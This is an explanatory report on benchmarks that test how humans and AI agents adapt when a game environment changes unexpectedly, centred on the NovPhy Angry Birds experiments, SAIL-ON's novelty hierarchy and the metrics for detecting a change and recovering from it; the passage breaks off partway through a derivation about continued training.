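# Human and AI performance when an environment changes unexpectedly: what novelty benchmarks show

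## How is adaptation to a sudden change tested, and what counts as recovery?

Novelty benchmarks test how well a player copes when its environment stops working as it did before. In many of them, a person or computer program plays a game until it is competent. The experimenters then change something, such as the direction of gravity or the key that opens a door, and record the effect on the player's results. In related tests, the player starts in a game whose rules it has never seen. Researchers use both kinds of test to compare people with artificial intelligence (AI), since a program that plays a fixed game very well can still fail when a small part of the game changes.

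*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that uses the video game Angry Birds, gives the example of a cyclist who is used to normal roads and meets one that rain has made slick. The cyclist may misjudge things at first, but soon rides safely again by adjusting speed and braking smoothly. The cyclist is an agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, and the environment is what the agent acts in. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), another benchmark, counts everything except the agent's decision-making as environment, even its own body and sensors, so a worn brake pad is a change in the environment, just as a wet road is. The dry rides on which the cyclist learned make up the training distribution, the range of situations an agent learns from, and the wet road lies outside it.

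Many of the artificial agents in these tests learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, a benchmark in which agents gather materials and craft objects on a grid, state it in the usual way. At time $t$ the agent receives a description of the current state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, $R_{t+1}$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

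$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The resulting policy suits the environment that produced the rewards. A cyclist who had learned in this way to brake hard on dry roads would keep doing so in the rain until enough falls had lowered the value of hard braking.

Goel and colleagues call a world closed when the agent knows every concept relevant to its task in advance. Chess and Go are the standard examples. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, named both games when it announced a programme on open worlds, where new situations keep arising. The programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), ran until 2023 and sponsored the work on NovPhy and part of the work on NovGrid.

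*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) defines the task for an agent that has good enough expertise for some range of environments and limited experience in an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have hurt its performance. The agent must determine when the change came and revise its expertise so that its performance is acceptable again. The limit on experience rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, which would often recover eventually but, as Langley points out, may need millions of runs. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) also excludes the way makers of self-driving cars handle surprises, which is to collect data from many vehicles and have developers retrain the software, because an open-world agent has to cope by itself and in real time.

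### What SAIL-ON counted as novelty

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". An explicit assumption is one that a programmer wrote down, for example in a shot-aiming routine that assumes gravity points downward. An implicit assumption is a by-product of training. For example, an agent that has only seen the slingshot on the left may be unable to shoot from the right.

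Researchers disagree about whether novelty depends only on the environment or also on the agent. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define it as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. If novelty depended on experience, they argue, nobody could compare two agents on the same novelty unless they had identical histories. Goel and colleagues instead define something as novel to an agent if the agent has not encountered it and cannot work it out from what it knows. Under this definition, a mirrored floor plan is novel to an agent that relies on a fixed layout, but may not be to one that steers by measuring distances to nearby objects.

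The dispute over how to define novelty matters for comparisons between people and AI agents, because an experimenter can expose them all to the same change but can't equalize their past experience. A slippery floor, for example, is familiar to most adults but new to an agent trained only on high-friction surfaces. A workable definition requires a change in the environment that breaks an assumption the agent learned or was built with.

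SAIL-ON sorted novelties into a hierarchy so that agents would face more than one kind of surprise. DARPA's first version was a prototype, and the call invited corrections. The final version has eight levels, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with examples from chess. Gamage and colleagues designed one novelty for each level in Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot and passes a level by destroying every pig with the birds supplied. Their normal version of the game also contains "Air Turbulence", an updraught that is classed in the hierarchy as an actor with its own purpose.

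| Level | What is new | Chess (Holder and colleagues) | Angry Birds (Gamage and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board gains columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Actors other than the player | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | A fan blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | How those other actors behave | The opponent takes longer over each move | Air Turbulence pushes up harder |
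| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things at once | Capturing a piece also costs the capturer one | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Relations | Static relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The slingshot moves from the left to the right |
| Environments | Features that belong to no particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity points upward |
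| Goals | What the other actors aim at | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Air Turbulence pushes down instead of up |
| Events | A series of changes of state | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts once the first bird is dead |

The names "actions" and "goals" are misleading because they refer to the other actors in the environment, not the player, although the chess example for goals also changes what the player has to do. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) also uses different labels, listing "rules" where the final version has the environment. Molineaux and colleagues later defined the levels formally. They separate changes to an environment's dynamics, such as inverted gravity, from changes to the process that generates starting positions and scoring.

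The hierarchy does not rank novelties by difficulty. DARPA wanted quantitative measures of how hard each novelty would be for an AI system, but Holder and colleagues report that the programme found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on who attempts it.

SAIL-ON also required that the novelties surprise the people who built the agents. In earlier work, the same researchers often designed both the agent and its test, so they could prepare one for the other, knowingly or not. DARPA put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that evaluated them. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy made the results hard for outside reviewers to verify.

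### Three experiments that measure different things

Studies of AI and novelty use three experiments that readers can easily confuse.

In a mid-trial change, the environment changes partway through a run of tasks, as when rain starts during a cyclist's ride, and the player can keep learning.

In a frozen-agent test, experimenters train an agent on a game, fix its learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and run it on an altered version of the game. Because the parameters stay fixed, the test measures how well the agent's existing skill works in the altered version. Some agents do well on this test without adapting. Holder and colleagues describe SAIL-ON agents that maintained their performance because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed, and they class such agents as robust.

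In an unfamiliar-world test, the player starts in a game it has never seen and has to learn how it works by playing. The game itself does not change. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of this kind, and its scoring compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline.

Only the mid-trial change and the frozen-agent test require the player to give up something it has already learned. In an example from Balloch and colleagues, a yellow key opens a locked door during training and a blue key opens it afterwards. An agent that has successfully fetched the yellow key thousands of times has to stop fetching it, while a newcomer would try both keys. So a high score in unfamiliar worlds is weak evidence that a player can abandon an established habit. An agent that fails a frozen-agent test might still have recovered with practice, since the test gave it no chance to update what it had learned.

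### The trial

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out a protocol for mid-trial changes that works in any game:

1. The experimenters train the agent on normal tasks only, meaning tasks without the novelty.
2. A trial opens with more normal tasks. The agent attempts each one once, in the order given, and does not know how many there are.
3. At some point the tasks become novel, and they stay novel until the trial ends.
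4. For every task the experimenters record the result and the probability that the agent assigns to a change having occurred. A probability above a threshold, which the agent also supplies, counts as a report of a change.
5. The experimenters return the agent to its starting state and run the next trial.

Varying when the switch to novel tasks happens stops an agent from succeeding by counting tasks. Resetting the agent before each trial ensures that nothing carries over from earlier trials. Gamage and colleagues ran each agent through 40 trials for every combination of a novelty and a physical scenario, with 1 to 40 normal tasks and then 40 novel ones in each trial. Their human participants each played ten trials with different combinations, with 1 to 4 normal tasks and then 4 novel ones in each. People can't be reset, so by the tenth trial a participant has good reason to expect a change.

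The tasks must also be designed so that a player can't win while ignoring the novelty, because winning would then not be evidence of adaptation. Gamage and colleagues give the example of a bowling lane that turns slippery. The ball has to cross the lane to reach the pins, so the bowler has to deal with the slipperiness. They designed every novel task on this principle and paired it with a normal task that has a different solution. They concede that this makes the novelty rather easy to detect, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

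Experimenters must also decide whether to tell the agent when the environment has changed. In an informed evaluation, they tell the agent and score only its performance after the change. In an uninformed evaluation, the agent has to detect the change itself, and they score detection as well. An informed agent can keep its policy fixed through the normal tasks and switch on online learning, the updating of its parameters during the test, as soon as the change occurs. An uninformed agent has to decide whether three failures in a row are due to chance or to a change in the environment. It may damage a policy that still works if it reacts too soon, but it fails more tasks if it waits. NovPhy used the informed evaluation for learning agents and the uninformed one for agents that followed hand-written rules.

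### Measuring detection

Let $T$ be the set of trials. Call a trial $t$ correctly detected, and write $c_t=1$, if the agent reports no change during the normal tasks and reports one at some point during the novel tasks. Otherwise $c_t=0$. Let $d_t$ be the number of novel tasks up to and including the one at which the agent reports the change. The share of correctly detected trials (CDT) and the average detection delay (DD) are then

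$$\text{CDT}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}c_t \qquad\qquad \text{DD}=\frac{\sum_{t\in T}c_t\,d_t}{\sum_{t\in T}c_t}$$

Suppose that in ten trials an agent raises a false alarm in two, never notices the change in one, and detects it in the other seven after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8 novel tasks. Its CDT is 7/10, or 0.7, and its delay, averaged over those seven trials, is 21/7, or 3 tasks. Gamage and colleagues use this formula, which gives a best possible delay of 1. Pinto and colleagues count only the novel tasks that the agent misses before it reports the change, so their best value is 0, and one task must be added to their delays before comparing them with those of Gamage and colleagues.

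The delay covers only correctly detected trials. An agent that detects one change in ten, but does so immediately, has a perfect delay of 1 and a CDT of 0.1, so neither measure is very informative by itself.

Accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent correctly labels as normal or novel, can be badly misleading. Pinto and colleagues ran Angry Birds trials with 10 to 20 normal tasks followed by 100 novel ones. One agent correctly detected a certain novelty in 54% of trials but had an accuracy of 0.14. Another agent never correctly detected a different novelty, yet had an accuracy of 0.16. The long run of novel tasks explains these scores. The first agent took about 53 of them on average to react, and every one it missed counted as an error. The second gained from labels that came after a false alarm or from normal tasks that it did not flag.

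Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that success after a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. An agent can adjust its aim without detecting any change, and people do this too.

### Measuring adaptation

For adaptation the raw material is the pass rate at each position in the novel sequence. Let $s_{i,t}$ be 1 if the agent passes the $i$-th novel task of trial $t$ and 0 if it fails. Averaging over trials gives

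$$p_i=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}s_{i,t}$$

With $n$ novel tasks in a trial, asymptotic performance (AP) is the average pass rate over the last $m$ of them, and the area under the success curve (AUS) is the average over all of them:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{AUS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

AP measures how well the agent performs in the end. AUS is also higher when the agent reaches that level sooner. Gamage and colleagues print the sum for AP as starting at $n-m$, which is a mistake because it would add $m+1$ pass rates but divide by $m$.

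An invented case shows how the two measures behave. An agent's pass rate rises evenly from 0.10 on the first novel task to 0.70 on the twentieth, then holds at 0.70 for another 20 tasks. Its AP over the last 20 tasks is 0.70. The first 20 tasks average 0.40, so its AUS is (0.40 + 0.70)/2, or 0.55. Now take a person who has only four novel tasks, with pass rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 when averaged over trials. The person's AP over the last two tasks is 0.80 and the AUS is 0.65. (The misprinted sum would give an AP of 1.10, an impossible pass rate.)

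The agent looks slightly worse than the person in this example, scoring 0.10 lower on both measures. But its AP window starts after 20 novel tasks, while the person's starts after two. Over its first four tasks, the agent averages about 0.15, compared with the person's 0.65. Gamage and colleagues used these same lengths, with $m=20$ for agents and $m=2$ for people, so comparing their scores also requires looking at the early part of the agents' curves. The mismatch also disadvantages people somewhat, because four tasks may be too few to show how good a person would eventually become.

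A smooth average curve can also come from abrupt learning. Suppose the agent played forty trials. In four it passed every novel task from the start, in twelve it never passed one, and in the other twenty-four it switched from always failing to always passing between the second and the twentieth task. If those changes were spread evenly over that range, the average curve would be almost exactly the one just described, even though the agent did not improve gradually in any single trial.

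Balloch and colleagues measure the same process from other angles:

- **Resilience** is the score of the trained agent on the changed environment, before any adaptation, minus the score of an agent that acts at random there. It comes closest to what a frozen-agent test measures.
- **One-shot adaptive performance** is the score after a single episode in the changed environment, an episode being one attempt from start to finish.
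- **Adaptive efficiency** is the number of interactions with the environment that the agent needs before its performance levels off.
- **Asymptotic adaptive performance** is the level at which it settles, again measured from the random agent's score.

Goel and colleagues measure the initial damage as the success rate before the change minus the success rate immediately after it. If an agent falls from 0.90 to 0.10 and random play scores 0.05, its loss is 0.80 and its resilience, measured against random play, is 0.05.

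Adaptive efficiency, the measure that needs the most careful reading, counts individual steps. One attempt at reaching a door on a grid can take many steps, so a figure from NovGrid cannot be compared with a number of Angry Birds levels without conversion. Adaptive efficiency also doesn't measure how well the agent ends up performing, so an agent that soon settles at a poor score will look efficient.

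### Recovered by what standard?

Researchers can measure an agent's recovery against its own pass rate before the change or against the pass rate that people reach on the same novel tasks. Gamage and colleagues use both. They describe the ideal agent as one whose performance drops when the change comes and returns to normal within a few tasks, and they treat the human results as a milestone for AI to reach.

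An agent can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. If it passed 30% of its normal tasks and later passes 30% of the novel ones, it has fully recovered relative to its own earlier performance, but it is still far below a person who passes 80%. An agent that drops from 95% to 82% has not fully recovered, but it still does better than that person.

An agent's score before the change is a poor standard for judging recovery if the change alters how hard the game is. Balloch and colleagues distinguish barrier novelties, which lengthen the best solution (a door now needs two keys), from shortcut novelties, which shorten it (the door no longer needs a key), and delta novelties, which leave its length unchanged (the door needs a different key). Even a perfect player may score below its old level after a severe barrier, while an agent that has learned nothing since the change may score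 above its old level after a shortcut.

SAIL-ON's evaluators dealt with this by bringing in a baseline agent, a strong player of the normal game with no machinery for handling novelty. Write $P_{\alpha}$ for the performance of the agent under test and $P_{\beta}$ for that of the baseline. Holder and colleagues give two ratios, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI):

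$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}+P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

NRP compares the tested agent's performance after the change with the baseline agent's performance before it, so the score also depends on whether the change made the task harder or easier. PTI compares both agents on the same novel tasks after the change, and a value of 0.5 means they perform equally well. If the tested agent passes 70% of the novel tasks and the baseline passes 10%, PTI is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or about 0.88.

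Pinto and colleagues had used earlier versions of both measures, each scaled so that 0.5 meant parity with the baseline. The two measures gave very different results in one of their Angry Birds cases, where the change made high scores harder for everyone to get. One agent scored 0.12 when compared with the baseline's scores from before the change, but 0.74 when compared with the baseline's scores on the same novel tasks. Judged only by the first comparison, the agent would have appeared to fail, even though it was coping with the new game much better than players that could not adapt.

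Using human performance as the standard avoids this problem, because people face the harder tasks too. But it cannot separate the ability to adapt from what people already know about wind, magnets and slippery floors.

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues propose a higher standard than either of these. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, like the immune system, meaning it should adapt quickly to adverse events and also get better at handling them. Measuring that would take a series of changes, with the agent keeping what it learned from each. Langley's 2019 proposal came close, with a curve that falls and climbs again each time something new happens. A SAIL-ON trial contains only one change, and the experimenters then reset the agent, which erases what it learned.

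## How did people and AI agents compare when the physics of Angry Birds changed?

Gamage and colleagues used NovPhy to compare 47 people with 11 computer programs in trials where Angry Birds changed partway through. On the third and fourth levels after a change, people passed about 84% of their attempts. The two best programs, which had a component designed to help them adapt, passed about 45% of theirs after twenty levels of practice, and none of the other nine averaged more than 20%. None of the programs used a language model, so the results describe only hand-coded play and reinforcement learning as of 2023, when the experiments were done.

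### Forty combinations of novelty and physics

Gamage and colleagues built NovPhy on Science Birds, an open-source copy of Angry Birds made for research. They applied each of their eight novelties to five kinds of level, making 40 combinations. The player has to destroy the pig with one impact in single-force levels and with several in multiple-force levels. In rolling, falling and sliding levels, the player has to make an object roll, fall or slide onto the pig. Testing every combination shows whether an agent that copes with wind when rolling a ball also copes with it when dropping a block.

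The researchers designed a template by hand for each combination, and a program turned it into 350 levels by moving the objects and adding irrelevant ones as distractions. They then made the matching normal template by removing the novelty and adjusting the layout until a player could solve the level in a different way.

In the rolling level with magnetic wood, for example, the player has to get a round stone up a ramp. Round wooden objects now repel one another and attract everything else, so a wooden ball helps pull the stone up the slope. The magnetic ball looks like an ordinary one, so a player can learn about the magnetism only by watching how things move. Inverted gravity is much easier to see, because loose objects fall upward until a platform stops them, balls roll up ramps, and a bird's path curves towards the sky.

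Gamage and colleagues divided each solution into three phases: the immediate effect of the shot, the events that follow, and the contact that completes the level. Every novelty had to alter at least one phase so that no player could bypass it. Most alter the middle one. The two novelties that defeated every program, the moved slingshot and inverted gravity, also alter the immediate effect of the shot in all five kinds of level.

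### The people and the programs

The human players were unpaid volunteers aged 20 to 35. None was an experienced Angry Birds player, and some had never played it. Each person's ten trials took 25 to 30 minutes on average. After every level, players reported whether they had noticed a novelty. Covering all 40 combinations took four different sets of ten trials, so only about 12 people played each combination.

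Each program played 64,000 novel levels, 40 in each trial, while all the people together played fewer than 2,000.

Three of the programs followed hand-written rules and had competed in AIBIRDS, an annual contest for Angry Birds programs. Datalab chooses among six strategies, such as hitting a round block or knocking down a structure, based on the objects and birds available. Eagle's Wing has five strategies. Pig Shooter shoots at a randomly chosen pig. A fourth program released the bird from random positions as a baseline.

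Six of the programs were versions of two reinforcement learners. One learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each available action so that the agent can choose the best one. The other, Relational, added a module for working out how objects relate to one another. The Offline versions did not learn after training, the Online versions resumed training once the novelty appeared, and the Adapt versions used NAPPING, a component that replaces the trained policy only in situations where that policy has stopped working. The eleventh program, Naive Adapt, started as Pig Shooter. After a change, it searched for a combination of target, trajectory and delay that solved a level, then reused that combination until it failed.

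All the programs could request a screenshot or a list of the objects' outlines and colours, but not their masses or friction, which nobody can observe directly in the real world either. They also had a trajectory planner, which calculated where to release the bird to hit a given target under normal conditions.

### Noticing the change

People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first novel level (the average delay was 1.07 levels). Gamage and colleagues told all the learning agents and Naive Adapt when the change came, so among the AI agents they measured detection only for the hand-coded programs and the random one. On average across the eight novelties, Datalab and Eagle's Wing each detected 45% of changes, after about 8 and 10 levels respectively. The random program detected 28%, and Pig Shooter 15%.

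These programs had much less information about the game than people did, because their detector used only pass rates. For the three hand-coded programs, it compared the last ten results with the program's known pass rate on normal levels and reported a change if the difference exceeded 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose a program normally passes 80% of levels. Over ten independent attempts the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/10}$, or about 0.13, so the detector reports a change when the program passes six or fewer. That happens by chance about 12% of the time, even when the game hasn't changed. One false alarm spoils the whole trial, and a program that plays up to 40 normal levels has many more chances to raise one than a person who plays at most four.

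If a program already fails most normal levels, its pass rate can't fall much further, so a change in the game is harder to detect from its results. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, every participant noticed, but Datalab detected the change in only 27% of trials. Gamage and colleagues tried several detector settings and kept the best one for each program, so the programs' scores, if anything, overstate how well they detect changes. The results show that tracking wins and losses is a worse way to detect a change than looking at the screen.

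People had more trouble with changes they couldn't see. Their lowest detection rate was for a stronger updraught in single-force levels, which looks the same as before and requires only a slight change in the angle of the shot. The people who missed it did about as well as those who noticed, so they had evidently corrected their aim without realising that the game had changed. But when the updraught reversed direction in rolling levels, the shot needed a large correction, and people who failed to detect the change did significantly worse.

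Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, had already studied how hard such invisible changes are to find. They reasoned that a changed physical property shows up only in some kinds of movement. If stone has become more slippery, for example, a stone block must slide before anyone can tell, and knocking it off a ledge would not reveal the change. They therefore used each level's layout to calculate how hard the change would be to detect in that level, assuming the player knows perfectly how objects normally move.

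The calculation combines two scores. One reflects the chance that a random shot is uninformative. If a bird can reach $N$ objects, and hitting $n$ of them would make the changed object move in a revealing way, the share of uninformative targets is

$$M=\frac{N-n}{N}$$

If $M$ is below 1, the calculation stops. If $M$ is 1, no available shot can reveal the change, so the method simulates the shot that disturbs the most relevant objects, recalculates $M$ for the new layout and adds it to the total. The first score is this total divided by the number of birds. The second score is the number of these shots a player would waste before one revealed the change, also divided by the number of birds.

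In a level with three birds and eight reachable objects, two of which would reveal the change, $M$ is 6/8, so the first score is 0.75/3, or 0.25. The second score is 0 because the best shot reveals the change at once. If instead nothing can reveal the change on the first shot, but that shot opens up the structure so that three of the six objects then reachable would reveal it, the first score is (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5, and the second is 1/3. With equal weights, the difficulty rises from about 0.13 to 0.42, although the novelty is the same.

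Pinto and colleagues tested the measure on 20 volunteers. After practising on ten normal levels, each person played 15 novel ones, once each, in which pigs fell more slowly, wood was bouncier or stone was harder to destroy. All the players noticed the slow-falling pigs in the levels rated easy by the measure, and none did in those rated hard. Detection of the other two changes was also most common in the easy levels and least common in the hard ones. NovPhy's 96% therefore depends partly on its levels, in which every player has to deal with the novelty. People would miss more changes in a game they could win without touching the changed object.

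### Passing levels after the change

The table gives asymptotic performance (AP), measured over the last two novel levels for people and the last 20 for programs. Each figure is an average across the five kinds of level. The bottom two rows are simple means, computed for this report from the results for the separate novelties.

| Novelty | People | DQN Offline | DQN Online | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt |
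|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (new colour) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Agents (fan) | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Actions (stronger updraught) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Interactions (magnetic wood) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Relations (slingshot on the right) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environments (inverted gravity) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
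| Goals (updraught reversed) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Events (storm) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average of all eight | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Average without relations and environments | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

DQN Offline did reasonably well only when an object changed colour. This hardly affected the shot it needed to take, so its score of 0.65 reflects robustness rather than adaptation. For the fan, the magnets and both changes to the updraught, its pass rate was 10% or lower. DQN Online, which resumed training, averaged only 0.04 more than DQN Offline, so 40 levels were far too few for ordinary reinforcement learning to replace a policy that no longer worked.

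The Adapt agents did much better with the same 40 levels. For the fan, DQN Adapt passed 73% of levels and DQN Online passed 21%, though both started from the same kind of trained network. So despite the early failures, parts of the trained network still worked in the changed game, and NAPPING could keep them.

### A planner that assumed normal gravity

When the slingshot moved or gravity flipped, every learning agent scored zero or close to it. People found these changes among the easiest, passing 97% of levels when the slingshot moved and 92% when gravity flipped. Gamage and colleagues trace the agents' failure to the trajectory planner. The agents chose a target and relied on the planner to aim, but its calculation was based on the normal game.

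*Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) lists the choices such agents have in its own Angry Birds experiment. An agent picks an object to aim at, chooses a high or low trajectory, and can shift the aiming point up or down by 15, 25 or 35 pixels. It always fires at full strength. These options allow small corrections, but a bird that curves upward after the physics changes needs a large one.

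Ordinary projectile motion shows how large. A bird launched at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ under gravity $g$ has, after travelling a horizontal distance $x$, the height

$$y=x\tan\theta-\frac{g x^2}{2v^2\cos^2\theta}$$

A planner solves this equation for the angle that brings the bird to its target. When gravity flips, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the same shot passes above the target by $gx^2/(v^2\cos^2\theta)$. For a target level with the slingshot and at the limit of the bird's range, the planned angle is 45 degrees, and the bird would pass over the target at a height of twice the target's distance from the slingshot. The correct shot is the old one aimed down instead of up. A person dragging the bird with a mouse can try that shot at once, but the planner did not offer it to the agents.

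The random program, which chose release points directly instead of using the planner, passed 3% of the inverted-gravity levels, while the learning agents passed none. The zeros are weak evidence of how well the agents learned, because practice could not have led them to a shot they were unable to take. They do show that the agents failed as complete systems.

Leaving out these two novelties gives a better idea of what the adapting agents could learn. Their averages rise to 0.58 and 0.59, compared with 0.80 for people, which roughly halves the gap.

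### Where adapting did not help

The storm results are harder to explain. DQN Offline passed 27% of these levels, and the two Adapt agents passed 21% and 20%. The differences are within the margins of error, so adapting probably did no harm, but it clearly didn't help. Gamage and colleagues don't explain why. The storm starts only when the first bird is dead, and the solution to the rolling level is to waste that bird and use the wind to help the second. As Xue and colleagues describe it, NAPPING judges a shot in Angry Birds by the number of pigs it destroys immediately, and looks for a replacement if it destroys none. They acknowledge that this strategy is greedy and ignores the long-run value of an action. It would lead an agent to reject the wasted first shot that the solution requires.

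The same weakness may explain the agents' low scores on multiple-force levels, where it takes more than one hit to kill a pig. Across the eight novelties, DQN Adapt averaged 0.11 on these levels, Relational Adapt 0.16 and people 0.87. Both agents scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on rolling, falling and sliding levels.

On magnetic wood, the Adapt agents beat people, with APs of 0.75 and 0.72 against 0.69. They also had a higher area under the success curve (AUS). The lead in AP is small compared with the margins that Gamage and colleagues report, which are 0.16 for DQN Adapt and 0.07 for people. Some of the lead probably comes from aiming, since a person may understand that the ball is magnetic and still miss. People did worst on levels that demanded a very accurate shot, such as single-force and sliding levels with magnetic wood.

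### How fair was the comparison?

The Adapt agents had ten times as many novel levels as people, and their AP left out the first 20. To estimate the effect of this extra practice, we can calculate the average score for the first half of the novel levels from the published scores. AP covers the second half and AUS covers all of them, so the first-half average is $2\times\text{AUS}-\text{AP}$. For magnetic wood, people went from 0.47 on their first two levels to 0.69 on their next two. DQN Adapt went from 0.53 over its first 20 levels to 0.75 over its next 20. The scores are similar, but people improved in a tenth as many levels.

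Across all eight novelties, people's pass rate rose from about 0.65 to 0.84 within four levels, while DQN Adapt's rose from 0.38 to 0.44 within forty. Gamage and colleagues compared the pass-rate curves directly and found that neither Adapt agent reached the human pass rate within the number of levels people had. People were still improving when their trials ended.

The learning agents had two further advantages. They had information about when the change occurred, but this was a limited advantage because people noticed the change almost immediately. The experimenters also trained each agent on normal levels from the same template that opened its trial, whereas people had only one to four normal levels to get used to it. This specialised training also had a drawback, because the agent learned a single solution very thoroughly just before that solution stopped working.

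Other features of the experiment favoured people. They were asked after every level whether anything was new, so they knew that something might be. They also remembered their earlier trials. With ten trials and only eight novelties, at least two of each participant's trials must have repeated a novelty they had already seen in another kind of level. Someone who had worked out the magnets while rolling a ball could use that knowledge when sliding a block. People could also draw on their everyday knowledge of physics.

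None of this accounts for the difference in speed. Even if people benefited from what they remembered, the Adapt agents needed far more levels to make a smaller improvement, even though they were told exactly when to start adapting. The difference in final performance is less certain, because it includes two novelties that the agents' planner made practically impossible and several where accurate aiming mattered as much as understanding. The human results also come from a fairly small group of young adults. In the 2024 journal version of their work, Gamage and colleagues still concluded that people were far ahead and that agents that could adapt typically did so more slowly.

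### Other results from Angry Birds

The adapting agents did much better on a different set of changes. Xue and colleagues tested them on the seven novelties of the 2022 AIBIRDS competition, again with 40 trials per novelty and 40 novel levels per trial. After training for 20,000 episodes on levels from seven templates, the agents passed just over 90% of normal levels. Their pass rate fell below 40% when the novelty appeared and recovered to about 80% by the end of the trial. OpenMIND, the planning program that had won the competition, passed over 80% of normal levels and a little over 40% of novel ones. The experimenters again told the agents about the change, and no people took part.

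The choice of novelties probably accounts for much of the improvement over NovPhy. The competition had a slingshot twice the normal height, for instance, but not one on the opposite side of the screen, and gravity always pointed down. Giving every object the colour of a pig had little effect on the adapting agents, because they read each object's label and ignored its colour. Replacing the outlines in the list of objects with circles made a version of Naive Adapt crash, because its code was written for outlines with corners.

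The adapting agents fully recovered from every competition novelty except one, a new object, a bone, that the player had to destroy to pass the level. Adjusting the shot was not enough, because the agent had to discover that the aim of the game had changed. A method that scores each shot by the pigs it destroys gives no credit for hitting a bone.

The closest result for language models comes from the ordinary game. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 34 Angry Birds levels. The models saw a screenshot of each level and replied with an angle and a power for the shot. The best model passed 41% of the levels, compared with 65% for non-expert human players. The test used mid-2025 models such as Claude 4.0 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Because the physics never changed, the 24-point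 gap reflects how well the models played the normal game. To turn this into a novelty test, experimenters would have to change the physics and also widen the controls, which accept only angles from 0 to 90 degrees. That range rules out the downward shots that inverted gravity calls for, as NovPhy's planner does.

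## By what methods do agents recover after a change, and how much practice do they need?

Gamage and colleagues found that in NovPhy, agents with NAPPING recovered far better than agents that only continued training. In some combinations of novelty and level, the NAPPING agents matched people's final scores. Other agents recover by repairing a plan, using a description of the game that people wrote for them. Agents need anywhere from a few attempts to millions of steps of practice, and the methods that need the least usually depend on information that designers supplied in advance.

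### Continuing to train the same network

The simplest method is ordinary online learning, in which the agent uses each reward or failure after the change to adjust the same parameters that produced its old behaviour.

Balloch and colleagues tested how an agent recovers from a change in NovGrid, using a 6×6 room with two keys and a locked door. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that changes the policy a little at each update. For the first 500,000 steps one key opened the door, and after that only the other key did. The agent's score fell to about 0.05 (random play scores 0), then rose to 0.22 after one more episode. It levelled off at 0.8 after roughly 300,000 further steps, still below its score before the change.

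The agent played just under 2,000 episodes in its first 500,000 steps, or about 250 steps per episode. At that rate, 300,000 steps is about 1,200 attempts at learning that a different key opens the door. Balloch and colleagues gave the agent no special means of adapting and present its result as a lower bound for better methods.

Continued training is slow because the old habit is strong and because rewards become scarce once it fails. A simplified case shows how the two are connected. Suppose the agent picks up the correct new key with probability $q$ and the old key otherwise, with $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a number that training adjusts. If opening the door earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is $J=q$, and its slope is

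$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=q(1-q)$$

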